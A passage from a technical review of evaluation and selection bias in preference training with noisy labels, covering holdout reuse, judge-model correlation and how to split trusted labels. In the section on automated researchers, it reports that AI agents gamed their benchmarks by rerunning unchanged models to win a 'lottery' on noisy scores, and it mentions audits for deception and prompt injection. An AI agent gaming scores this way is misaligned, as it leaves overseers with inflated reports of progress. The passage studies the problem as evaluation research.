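The calculation for 50 settings assumes that the team fixes its list in advance. Usually the team looks at the scores before deciding what to try next, which can inflate them much more. If 50 models guess at random, the best of them will score about 55% on 500 pairs. A team could instead reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 50. The vote would score about 60% on the same pairs but would still be right only 50% of the time on new ones. With 500 random models, the best would score about 57% and the vote about 79%.

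*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes limiting this problem by controlling how much each score reveals. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, runs as a program between the developer and the held-out data.

1. The developer submits a model, and the program computes its score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the model hasn't noticeably overfitted.
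3. If they are further apart than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the holdout score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the holdout retires.

Thresholdout's guarantee covers a very large number of questions, as long as only a limited number of them expose overfitting. In a demonstration, the labels were unrelated to the input features, so no model could truly do better than 50%. Ordinary reuse of the holdout gave an accuracy estimate above 60%, while Thresholdout's answers stayed close to 50%.

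The basic method doesn't suit noisy preference data. At a 30% flip rate, a model that is right on 80% of pairs agrees with only 62% of the crowd's labels, so its training and trusted scores differ by 18 points even without overfitting. Because of that gap, nearly every question would use up some of the budget. The team could compare scores on two trusted sets instead, but with only a few hundred pairs in each, the threshold and added noise would have to be so large that they would hide many of the differences the team cares about.

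Studies of real test sets have found less damage than the theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Models that scored higher on the old images also tended to lose less accuracy. If the latest models had been heavily tuned to the old test set, they should have lost more. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

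Testing the models on the same examples helps explain these results, because similar models make similar mistakes and chance has less effect on which one scores best. The two image benchmarks also had large test sets, of 10,000 and 50,000 images. The standard error with 500 pairs is ten times as large as with 50,000, so these studies give little reassurance to a team with a few hundred trusted pairs.

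### The PACMR-DPO threshold

A recent preference-training paper shows how hard it can be to tell whether a test set has influenced a choice. PACMR-DPO, the method that replaces trusted pairs with reworded prompts, ignores any pair on which the model's confidence is below a threshold. Qu and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 by their win rates against plain DPO, and kept 0.60. The table compares those win rates, in per cent, with those of Dr. DPO, a DPO variant designed to be robust to changes in the training data's distribution.

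| Task and added flips | Dr. DPO | PACMR-DPO, 0.55 | PACMR-DPO, 0.60 | PACMR-DPO, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 55.4 | 54.6 | 61.6 | 50.9 |
| Summaries, 30% | 60.9 | 61.0 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Summaries, 40% | 49.6 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 52.6 |
| Anthropic-HH, 20% | 60.5 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 68.0 |
| Anthropic-HH, 30% | 60.6 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 65.4 |
| Anthropic-HH, 40% | 39.9 | 36.9 | 40.6 | 39.3 |

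PACMR-DPO has a higher win rate than Dr. DPO in all six rows at a threshold of 0.60, but in only three at each of the other two thresholds. On the summaries with 20% flips, which method has the higher win rate depends on the threshold. This dependence is slightly weaker when losses are also counted, because the two methods tie on wins minus losses at 0.55.

All six figures for the 0.60 threshold reappear unchanged in the paper's main results, so they almost certainly come from the same evaluation. The appendices list 800 sampled test prompts for each task and no second set of evaluation prompts. They also list validation splits, including about 8,000 pairs for Anthropic-HH, but Qu and colleagues don't describe using them to choose the threshold. They also don't say which prompts they used to compare thresholds or whether they had settled on 0.60 beforehand, though they present it as a compromise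 that follows from the comparison. The test prompts most likely influenced the choice, but the paper doesn't establish this.

If they did, luck in the sample of prompts would explain only a small part of PACMR-DPO's 6.3-point lead over Dr. DPO on the summaries with 20% flips. A 60% win rate on 800 prompts has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the best of three equally good thresholds would overstate its win rate by at most about 1.5 points on average. Qu and colleagues also used the same threshold in every row, even though 0.70 did better on Anthropic-HH with 20% flips. Luck affects the results less this way than if they had picked the best threshold for each row.

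Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, because every figure comes from a single random seed. If win rates varied across repeated runs of the same method with a standard deviation of four points, the bias from picking the best of three would rise to about 3.7 points, more than half of the lead. The actual variation is unknown. A middle threshold could also plausibly work best. In a check with a fixed model, a threshold of 0.55 kept 85% of the summary pairs but with less accurate temporary labels, while 0.70 kept only 45%. Running a few more seeds, with the threshold chosen on validation prompts, would show whether the middle threshold's advantage is real or due to chance.

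### Automated researchers and held-out tests

AI agents can now try out training methods far faster than people can, which makes selection bias more pressing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five agents to each reduce one of ten faults in a small language model, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again.

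The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test questions. The researchers hid another benchmark for each fault in files that only a separate evaluation program could read. They used this hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further tests, then ran Petri, an audit in which one model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. They describe the hidden benchmark as a validation set for that choice and Petri as the test, since they didn't use Petri to select anything. The top method on the agents' own scores beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the selected methods did better under Petri in almost every case.

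The agents' own scores needed this check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared the best agent method with the best idea from experienced human researchers, and they note that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Some agents also exploited the noise deliberately. Of 39 methods flagged for cheating, 26 involved rerunning an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If the standard error is two points, the best of five such runs will be on average 2.3 points above the model's true score.

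Methods that ranked higher didn't always behave better. The researchers audited four methods for each fault, taken from different parts of the ranking, and scored them on a scale where lower is safer. For deception, the audit score fell from 8.1 near the bottom of the ranking to 5.4 in the middle, but the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. This pattern could come from luck near the top of the ranking, or from a limit on how much the benchmarks can teach or on how safe such small models can become. Four methods per fault are too few to tell.

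A different problem, which a held-out set from the same source can miss, is that a method may work only on that source. In another experiment, a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Selection bias can't explain a difference that large. The method had learned something specific to the first benchmark, so new questions from that benchmark would probably have shown most of the same gain. This is a good reason to draw at least part of the test set from other sources.

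In later experiments with larger models, agents trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions, using the Petri audit to guide the search. The best solution scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the same audit guided the search, the 65% is a validation score by the definitions used here, and some of it may be luck.

### Overlap that the file names don't show

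Two splits can share information even when no pair appears in both. The most common cause is probably a prompt with several pairs. Suppose each prompt in the running example has four pairs, and the team draws its 50,000 noisy and 2,000 trusted pairs at random from the resulting pool. Almost every trusted pair will then share its prompt with a training pair. If 500 of the trusted pairs form the test set, about 8% of them will also share a prompt with one of the other 1,500 trusted pairs. The team can avoid both kinds of overlap by assigning all four pairs from each prompt to the same split.

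When copies of an example leak across splits, the effect on the score depends on their labels. If both copies have trusted labels, the score nearly always rises. If the copy is in the training split, its label is noisy, which helps the model when the label is right and misleads it when the label is wrong, so the score rises on balance if fewer than half of these labels are wrong. The problem is worse when the validation set is noisy and duplicates carry the same wrong label, because a model that memorises the error in training then scores higher in validation, which favours stopping too late.

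Near-duplicates cause the same problem and are harder to find. "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" and "Removing a wine stain from a rug" have no long phrase in common, so a search for identical text will miss them. The team can group prompts by meaning and assign each group to a single split, but it has to decide how similar prompts must be to share a group. If even loosely similar prompts are grouped together, the test measures how well the model handles new topics, which may be harder than the work it will do in practice.

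Sharing an annotator can also link two splits. If one careful judge labels both the meta set and the test set, and likes confident answers, the weights will favour pairs that teach confidence, and the model's confidence will then raise its test score. That score will fairly predict the judge's own verdicts but overestimate anyone else's. Using different judges for the two sets removes this link but leaves fewer judges for each.

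Judge models worsen the problem because a single model can label an entire dataset and then score every method trained on it. Suppose in 15 of 100 test comparisons, the judge model picks the longer response where careful people would pick the shorter one. The longer responses come from a method trained on labels cleaned by this model, and the shorter ones from a rival trained on human-checked labels. If the two methods split the other 85 comparisons evenly, the first method wins 57.5% of all comparisons according to the judge model and 42.5% according to the people.

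Qu and colleagues don't name the three language models that checked MWN-DPO's trusted pairs, so GPT-5.1, which scored the results, may have been one of them. Even if it was, it couldn't have changed a label unless the other two agreed. Any advantage from this overlap would have gone to MWN-DPO, so it can't explain why PACMR-DPO did about as well without trusted labels.

In the work on automated researchers, Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, and acted as auditor and judge in Petri. The rules barred the agents from training on text written by themselves or any larger model, and 74% of the methods used the small model's own responses. This removes the most direct way Claude's preferences could influence the trained model, but the agents still decided which of those responses to reward. Having people score a sample of the audits would show whether they agree with the judge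 model about the improvement.

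## When trusted labels are wrong or unrepresentative

Keeping the splits separate doesn't help much if the trusted pairs are flawed. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that checked labels are correct and that trusted pairs resemble the cases people will use the model for. Either assumption can fail without the other. For example, the labels may be perfect but cover only easy questions, or the pairs may be a random sample labelled by a careless judge. Making the labels more accurate can also make the pairs less representative, because a simple way to raise the share of correct labels is to discard pairs on which judges disagree, and those tend to be the hard ones.

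### Expert relabelling

The most direct way to make a trusted label is to have a qualified person judge the pair again. Researchers can estimate how often such people are wrong by having two of them judge the same pairs without seeing each other's answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of 1,331 preference pairs about legal questions, reports agreement of around 80% in such a check. If each judge errs independently with probability δ, the earlier formula for repeated judgements gives δ ≈ 11%. The check covered fewer than 70 pairs, only 5% of the set, so the true agreement rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, which would put δ between 5% and 18%.

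Expertise also helps more on some questions than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support on three scales. Their agreement, measured by a kappa where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.80 on Soothe, 0.69 on Reframe and 0.40 on Endorse. Agreement between the average lay rating and the average expert rating was 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41 on the same scales. On Endorse, then, the experts agreed with each other no better than the average lay rating agreed with theirs. The sample is small, however, and the experts' true agreement on Endorse could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

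### Agreement among annotators

A team can also collect several judgements per pair. Suppose three judges, each with an 11% error rate, label every pair independently. Their majority vote is wrong on about 3.5% of pairs. If the team keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, it discards 30% of the full set, and the error rate among the remaining pairs is 0.2%.

These figures depend on errors being equally likely on every pair. Two judges would also agree 80% of the time if they were always right on 60% of pairs and guessed on the other 40%. In that case, each judge is wrong on 20% of pairs, and so is the majority vote. Keeping only unanimous pairs still discards 30% of all pairs, but 7% of the remaining labels are wrong. The team can't tell from the agreement rate alone which situation it is in.

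Discussion can make judges agree more. The annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which compares long research reports, agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. In *EditScore* (2025), two experts discussed each set of edited images, and their rankings matched the majority vote of the full expert pool more than 97% of the time. Discussion lets judges catch each other's mistakes, but it also lets the more confident judge prevail. The formula for δ assumes independent answers, so agreement measured after discussion can't be used in it.

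### Agreement among language-model judges

Language models cost less than human annotators and agree with each other more often. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons and model annotators on more than 90%. The higher agreement could mean that the models are more accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

Recent measurements show that models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted the majority verdict of 100 people as correct. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. The people may have disagreed on some of these items, so the 9.1% probably includes some reasonable answers.

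Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. They made ten judges by prompting five small open models in two ways each, and with ρ = 0.21, n_eff is 3.5. Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on 400 preference pairs, but ρ was 0.56. Two independent judges of that accuracy would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs, and the measured rate was 7.7 times as high, or roughly 5%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three models' majority vote matched the reference label only 68% of the time, while the average single model matched it 71% of the time. Errors in the reference labels could account for some of that shortfall.

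Swapping one model judge for another is a weak check on whether labels are correct. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that changing the judge reversed only 1.2% of its preference pairs, which shows that the labels are stable but not that they are correct. Comparing model judgments with human ones is more informative. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), a group of models matched the majority of three experts in about 78% of cases.

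Some researchers use a reward model to correct existing labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), two reward models together decided which labels to keep and which to flip. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones, compared with 69% and 57% when a weaker reward model made the decisions. *RLTHF* (2025) treated such corrections as the ground truth for all its experiments. It trained a reward model on the original human labels, then flipped the 25% of Anthropic-HH labels that contradicted the model's predictions. Training with the flipped labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%, so the corrections probably fixed more errors than they introduced. But a reward model trained on labels from annotators who favour long answers may learn that preference and flip some correct labels. Tests that used these corrections as labels would then reward other models for the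 same bias.

Finding such problems still requires a small human-checked set. Hossain and colleagues use one to choose between majority voting and rules that discount redundant votes. With 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets, their procedure chose majority voting every time, so the more elaborate rules may rarely be worth using.

### When no single label is correct

All these error rates assume that each pair has a right answer. Many preference pairs may not have one, because careful judges can want different things from a response. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts often had reasonable grounds for disagreeing. The paper argues against using their labels as ground truth for accuracy scores, and instead compares a model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other.

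Disagreement between annotators doesn't always reflect a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues separate genuine preferences from answers that people give without having a view, form on the spot, or base on a different reading of the question. A genuine preference should usually stay the same when the question is asked later or in different words. Clearer instructions can also reduce disagreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) attaches a written criterion to each pair of responses, and the annotator judges which response meets it better. The project still removed 15% of its samples because the annotators couldn't reach a consensus.

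*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats disagreement as legitimate when two annotators rank the responses in the same order but differ about how bad the worse one is. It treats ratings that contradict the order as errors to filter out. This is convenient for training, but it doesn't allow for two people preferring opposite responses for good reasons.

A better reply accepts the objection and redefines the target η as the share of some population that prefers the first response. The DPO formulas already allow this, since η can lie between 0 and 1. Suppose 60% of users want a brief answer and 40% a detailed one. The best margin for the brief answer is then 0.41. If the trusted set records only the majority verdict on every such pair, η is in effect 1 and training pushes the margin up without limit. To represent both groups, the team can ask one randomly chosen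 member of the population about each pair. The resulting loss is unbiased when averaged over many pairs, even though no single label shows how divided people are. Measuring η for one pair to within ten percentage points would take about 100 judges.

The team can also score predictions against the spread of answers. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from annotator disagreement, did this with cross-entropy, a form of log loss. The team still has to decide whose preferences should count. A few qualified judges may have quite different preferences from the model's users, and choosing between them means deciding what the model is for.

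### Correct labels on the wrong examples

Suppose every trusted label is correct, and the team has to choose between two models.

| Model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Trusted set, 90% easy | Actual use, 50% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| B | 90% | 70% | 88.0% | 80.0% |

A leads B by 3.5 percentage points on the trusted set but trails by 2.5 points in use. A is 10 points worse on hard pairs and 5 points better on the rest, so its overall lead is 5 − 15h points, where h is the share of hard pairs. This lead disappears when a third of the pairs are hard.

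Keeping only unanimous pairs can produce this mix from a pool that is half easy. Suppose each annotator picks the better response with probability 0.97 on easy pairs and 0.60 on hard ones. Five annotators would all agree on 86% of the easy pairs but only 9% of the hard ones, so about 91% of the remaining pairs would be easy. With three annotators, about 77% would be easy, still enough to make A look better.

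*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, measured the effect of keeping only preference pairs on which all three annotators agreed. One evaluation set contained only unanimous pairs, and the other also included contested pairs, with one of the three labels drawn at random. Training a reward model on unanimous pairs raised its score on the first set from 66.8% to 70.9% but left its score on the second at 59.0%.

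The report concludes that researchers need unanimous pairs to measure progress, but a unanimous set can't show whether a model has improved on contested pairs, which users also produce. Contested pairs do add noise. When annotators split two to one, a model that always sides with the majority matches a randomly drawn label only two-thirds of the time. Collecting more judgements on those pairs would reduce the noise while keeping the pairs in the set.

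Other datasets show the same shift towards easy examples. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018) removed low-agreement examples, and average human accuracy rose from 93.1% to 96.1%. In *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations* (2023), the test set contained only lines on which the annotators agreed perfectly, and the model did better on it than on its training data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on pairs where a participant called one answer "much better". Those labels are more repeatable, but the results exclude pairs where the participant saw less difference between the answers.

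Selection can also favour hard pairs. *DeepResearch RewardBench* excludes pairs whose scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) shows that removing the examples a model finds easy tends to leave those on which people disagree. The choice of judges can narrow a set too. For part of *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), each expert wrote five questions on a topic they knew very well. Their knowledge should improve the judgements, but ordinary users may ask different questions.

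### Repairing the mix

The simplest safeguard is a random audit, in which the team draws pairs from the noisy data regardless of difficulty and checks every pair drawn, including the contested ones. This sample is representative of the noisy data, but not of future use if users ask different things.

Random audits need many labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) studied audits of 30,908 images, 8.09% of them mislabelled. Two versions of its method needed medians of 1,394 and 1,539 checks to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. An auditor using the method can look at the result after every check and stop at any time. If the sample size were fixed in advance, about 740 checks would be enough. At a flip rate near 25%, a fixed-size audit would need about 1,900 checks, almost all of the running example's 2,000 trusted labels.

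Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups before anyone checks the labels, then draws a set number from each. The team could group pairs by topic, by length or by whether two crowd workers agreed. This guarantees enough hard pairs, but the team needs to know how common each group is in use and can't treat a deliberately difficult sample as typical. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare test pairs from Anthropic-HH with similar pairs whose labels seemed to conflict with those of the test pairs. The model faulted 31.5% of the pairs that their method had flagged as suspicious, but only 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. Both figures depend on the judge, since any two of the three models they tried agreed on only 60–68% of the verdicts.

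If the trusted set already exists, the team can use importance weighting, which multiplies each pair's score by its group's share in actual use divided by its share in the set. In the example, easy pairs get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and hard pairs get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted scores are 77.5% for A and 80% for B, which are correct for actual use. However, if the set has 500 pairs, only 50 are hard, and these carry half the weight. The weighted set is only about as informative as 180 representative pairs, and A's score has a standard error of 3.5 points, larger than the 2.5-point gap between the models.

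Weighting also can't replace pairs that had no chance of entering the set. Qu and colleagues' recovery theorem likewise requires every pair to have some chance of being included. The hard pairs that survive an agreement filter are probably the easiest of the hard pairs. If model A is right on 75% of those but only 60% of all hard pairs, giving the surviving pairs more weight won't reveal the difference.

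The team can avoid choosing a single mix by reporting easy and hard pairs separately. Anyone who expects more than a third of their pairs to be hard can then see that B is the better choice. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) recommends controlling for ambiguity in test sets because its offensive-language classifiers performed much worse as annotator agreement decreased. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* found a similar drop. Each group needs enough pairs for these comparisons, since a score of 60% on 50 hard pairs has a standard error of seven points. Grouping by agreement also puts difficult questions together with questions of taste, and a low score means something different for each.

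### Damage in each split

A flawed meta set changes what the model learns. If the crowd mislabels 10% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, its flip rate is 25% in an even mix, but a meta set that is 90% easy gives an estimate of 13%, so rDPO corrects too little. Random mistakes by the judges raise the estimate instead. If 11% of the checked labels are wrong, the crowd will disagree with about 30% of them even though its true flip rate is 25%. Overestimating the rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the judges share the crowd's preference for long answers, the disagreement rate will be too low, and bilevel reweighting will favour labels it should discount.

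Random mistakes in a validation set, whether clean or noisy, mostly make settings harder to compare, while a shared bias or the wrong mix of pairs can favour the worse model. The loss from choosing a worse candidate is limited to the difference between the candidates, which is 2.5 points for A and B but could be much larger for a bad filtering threshold.

Flaws in the test set don't change the model, but they make its score misleading. The easy set overstates A's accuracy in use by 14 points. Wrong labels usually lower the score instead. If 11% of the labels were wrong at random, a model with 90% accuracy would score about 81%. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average in ten common benchmarks.

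Song and colleagues measured how such errors affect preference scores. Starting from 450 suspicious test pairs in Anthropic-HH, they identified 191 errors, some of them in the similar pairs used for comparison. Three language models disagreed with the dataset's label on about 37% of all test pairs but on 73–83% of the errors, so they lost points for choices that the judge model had rated as correct. The judge and the tested models may share some biases, which would exaggerate this effect. Song and colleagues also trained a model on the original training data and on three cleaned versions of it. Repairing the test labels raised all four scores by 0.7 to 0.9 points and didn't change their order. But the repair was limited, since the test set would contain more than 1,500 errors if 18.4% of its 8,552 labels are wrong.

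A team is least likely to notice a flaw that all its trusted splits share. If it draws the learning, tuning and testing splits from pairs on which annotators agreed, it will learn from easy pairs, choose model A and report a score of 91.5%. The three splits will give consistent results, so the team won't discover that the model scores 77.5% on what users actually ask until it tests the model on a sample of those requests.

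## Dividing a fixed number of trusted labels

Even if its 2,000 trusted pairs are correct and representative, the team has to decide how many to use for each purpose. It could also train the language model on them directly. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that training directly on clean labels often helped more in text classification than the methods that used them for validation or reweighting.

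### Validation labels left out of the count

Research on noisy labels has long assumed that a small clean set is available. *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022) calls this standard practice and lists early stopping, hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning as uses of the set, but not training on it directly. Zhu, Shen and Klakow, who co-wrote that paper, challenged the practice a year later in *Weaker Than You Think*.

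Two neighbouring fields had already debated how to divide labelled data. One is semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. As Zhu and colleagues recount, image researchers often trained on a few hundred labelled examples while keeping thousands more for validation, a practice that Oliver, Odena and colleagues criticised in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018). A method that trains on 250 labels and tunes on 5,000 uses 5,250 labels, and an ordinary classifier trained on most of them might well beat it. Some later work dropped the validation set and used the same settings for every dataset.

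Perez, Kiela and Cho raised a similar problem in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). Few-shot methods aim to teach a model a task from a handful of examples, but some give results that depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and choosing that wording takes more labelled examples. Later benchmarks either skipped detailed tuning or limited the number of validation examples.

With noisy labels the omission is more serious, because the training labels cost little and the validation labels may be most of the bill.

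### Eight datasets with labels made by rules

Zhu and colleagues used eight English datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision, in which programs or other cheap sources label the data. Four are for classifying whole texts (AGNews, IMDb, Yelp and TREC), two for classifying relations between things named in a text (SemEval and ChemProt), and two for finding names (CoNLL-03 and OntoNotes). One rule for IMDb, a set of film reviews, marks a review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". On IMDb and Yelp, which have two classes each, the combined rules mislabel about 26% and 27% of examples, close to the 25% flip rate in the running example.

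The researchers used RoBERTa-base, a small pre-trained language model, to compare ordinary training on the weak labels with four more elaborate methods. Ren and colleagues' method reweights the labels, MLC learns to correct them, and BOND and COSINE train the model partly on its own predictions.

They first varied the labels used to choose settings and the stopping point. With clean validation labels, every method outperformed the weak labels on the test set. With weak validation labels, the methods barely outperformed the weak labels and did no better than with random settings and no validation. As in George and colleagues' benchmark, the weak validation labels came from the same rules as the training labels, so they had the same mistakes.

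The methods needed only a little clean data for these choices. Zhu and colleagues tried 5 to 50 clean examples per class, or 50 to 500 sentences for the name-finding tasks. Improvement usually levelled off at about 30 examples per class or 200 sentences. On IMDb, most methods kept improving with more clean data, while on CoNLL-03 the amount made little difference.

They then trained RoBERTa on the same clean examples without the weak labels. They fixed the settings in advance and always trained for 6,000 steps, so they needed no validation data. COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods, did better with fewer than five clean examples per class. With ten per class, a model trained with LoRA beat COSINE on three of the four text-classification datasets. For IMDb and Yelp, this means 20 clean labels were more useful for training than for tuning a method that also had at least 20,000 weakly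 labelled reviews.

One exception was AGNews, where COSINE still led LoRA by about 1% with 20 examples per class, although another light form of fine-tuning beat COSINE. The relation datasets often needed 10 to 20 examples per class. For finding names, 50 sentences were enough on CoNLL-03, but OntoNotes needed 400. Training directly on the full validation sets, which range from about 200 to 12,000 examples, beat every weak-supervision method on all but one dataset.

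### Weak labels first, clean labels second

In a fairer test of weak supervision, the model also trains on the clean examples. Zhu and colleagues first trained a model with each method on the weak labels, using the clean examples for validation, and then continued training the model on those same clean examples. The second stage helped in most cases and removed most of the differences between methods. On every dataset, ordinary training on weak labels followed by clean fine-tuning did about as well as or better than COSINE and Ren and colleagues' reweighting.

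Reweighting gained less from the second stage and got worse on Yelp and OntoNotes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it had already learned much of what it could from the clean examples when setting the weights. Reweighting was also slow, taking about two hours on AGNews compared with 0.2 hours for ordinary training.

With 50 clean examples per class, or 500 sentences, the weak labels added little. The two-stage approach beat fine-tuning on the clean data alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

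Training on the clean examples last usually worked better than mixing them into the weak training set or filling half of every batch with them. In the running example, a final stage on the 2,000 trusted pairs alone would give them far more influence than mixing them into the 50,000 noisy ones.

Zhu and colleagues also varied how often the clean labels agreed with the weak ones. Fine-tuning worked best when they agreed on around 50% of examples and less well when they agreed on more than 70%, presumably because an example where the labels agree can't correct a mistake the model learned from the rules. In the running example, a random trusted sample would agree with the crowd on 75% of pairs, so the team might include a larger share of disagreements in the fine-tuning set.

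That choice has a drawback, because the judges' mistakes are more common among disagreements. If the judges are wrong on 5% of pairs, independently of the crowd, they are wrong on about 14% of the pairs where they and the crowd disagree. Disagreements are also less useful when the crowd's errors are random, because there is no shared mistake to unlearn.

The paper lists three limitations. A developer who already knows the noise rate may be able to choose some settings without clean data. All the tasks were in English, for which strong pre-trained models exist, and direct training may work less well in other languages. The weak labels mostly came from simple rules, so other kinds of noise could give different results.

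Zhu and colleagues end with three recommendations for papers on weak supervision:

1. Report how the settings were chosen and how far the choice relied on clean data.
2. Report how many clean examples a few-shot method would need to match the proposed method.
3. If the method uses extra clean data for any purpose, compare it with ordinary training on the weak labels followed by fine-tuning on the clean ones.

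### Harder tasks and larger models

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that the old benchmarks were too easy. They measured the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone matches the best approach that also uses weak labels. The crossover was below 200 on four of six older datasets, in line with the earlier result. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31 categories, it was above 1,000.

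Part of the disagreement comes from counting labels in total rather than per class. A thousand labels spread over 77 question types is about 13 per type, which is within the 10 to 20 per class that Zhu and colleagues often found sufficient. But the number of classes doesn't explain all of the disagreement. On ChemProt, which has ten classes, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the rules with help from a doctoral student in neuroscience, and the crossover rose from about 800 labels to 1,600. On a set of contract terms where more than 90% of examples belong to one class, 200 clean labels were not enough to reach the crossover.

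The reply makes a good case that weak labels can be useful. It makes a weaker case for the elaborate methods, because most of its results come from a simple majority vote among the rules, followed by ordinary training and fine-tuning on clean data. COSINE and another elaborate method did not consistently improve on this.

Larger language models have an advantage in such comparisons because they may need only a few examples to apply what they already know. Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. The model trained first on weak labels from a much smaller model, then on good labels. Labels used for early stopping counted towards the budget. The table gives the results, with costs measured in good labels. A weak label costs a tenth as much as a good one.

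| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, the best mixture spent roughly half on each kind of label. At 1,025, it spent only about 4% on weak labels. With 2,000 good labels, a team would gain little from buying weak ones. But the team here has already paid for its 50,000 crowd labels, and the experiment doesn't show that weak labels are useless when they are free.

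The case for small clean sets was even stronger with a larger model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 256 or even 1,024 clean examples didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but the same numbers brought out most of what the 70B version knew. Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on model size weak.

Labelling the examples on which the model was least certain after the weak stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, a gain within the variation between runs. The judges also have to wait for the weak stage to finish before they can start labelling.

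### Whether the result carries over to preference pairs

How much trusted pairs help as training data depends on what kind of mistakes the crowd makes. If the flips are random, the crowd's labels still contain the right information, but each label carries less of it. By the measure used earlier for rDPO, 50,000 pairs with a 25% flip rate are worth about 12,500 clean ones. Adding 1,000 trusted pairs would increase that by only 8%, and would reduce the error from limited data by about 4% if that error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. But if labeling rules mislabel every review containing a certain word, more labels from the same rules can't correct the mistake. A shared preference for long answers is closer to this case, and trusted pairs are then much more valuable as training data.

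Preference pairs also require a model to learn more from the labels. A pre-trained model may already be able to classify film reviews as positive or negative, so a few examples are enough to specify the task. But it has to learn from the labels how a particular group of judges weighs brevity against detail. Twenty trusted pairs are therefore unlikely to replace 50,000 crowd-labelled ones, though a thousand might correct a strong, simple bias.

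Recent work on reward models uses far larger trusted sets than the 256 and 512 pairs that Qu and colleagues gave MWN-DPO. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned weights for about 155,000 human preference pairs. For questions in science, mathematics and coding, they used 6,796 trusted pairs to learn the weights, 100 to decide when to stop, and another 6,796 for the test. Learned weights lowered the test loss by 15% compared with unweighted training. But unweighted training doesn't use the first 6,796 pairs, so this comparison doesn't show whether learning weights is a better use of them than fine-tuning.

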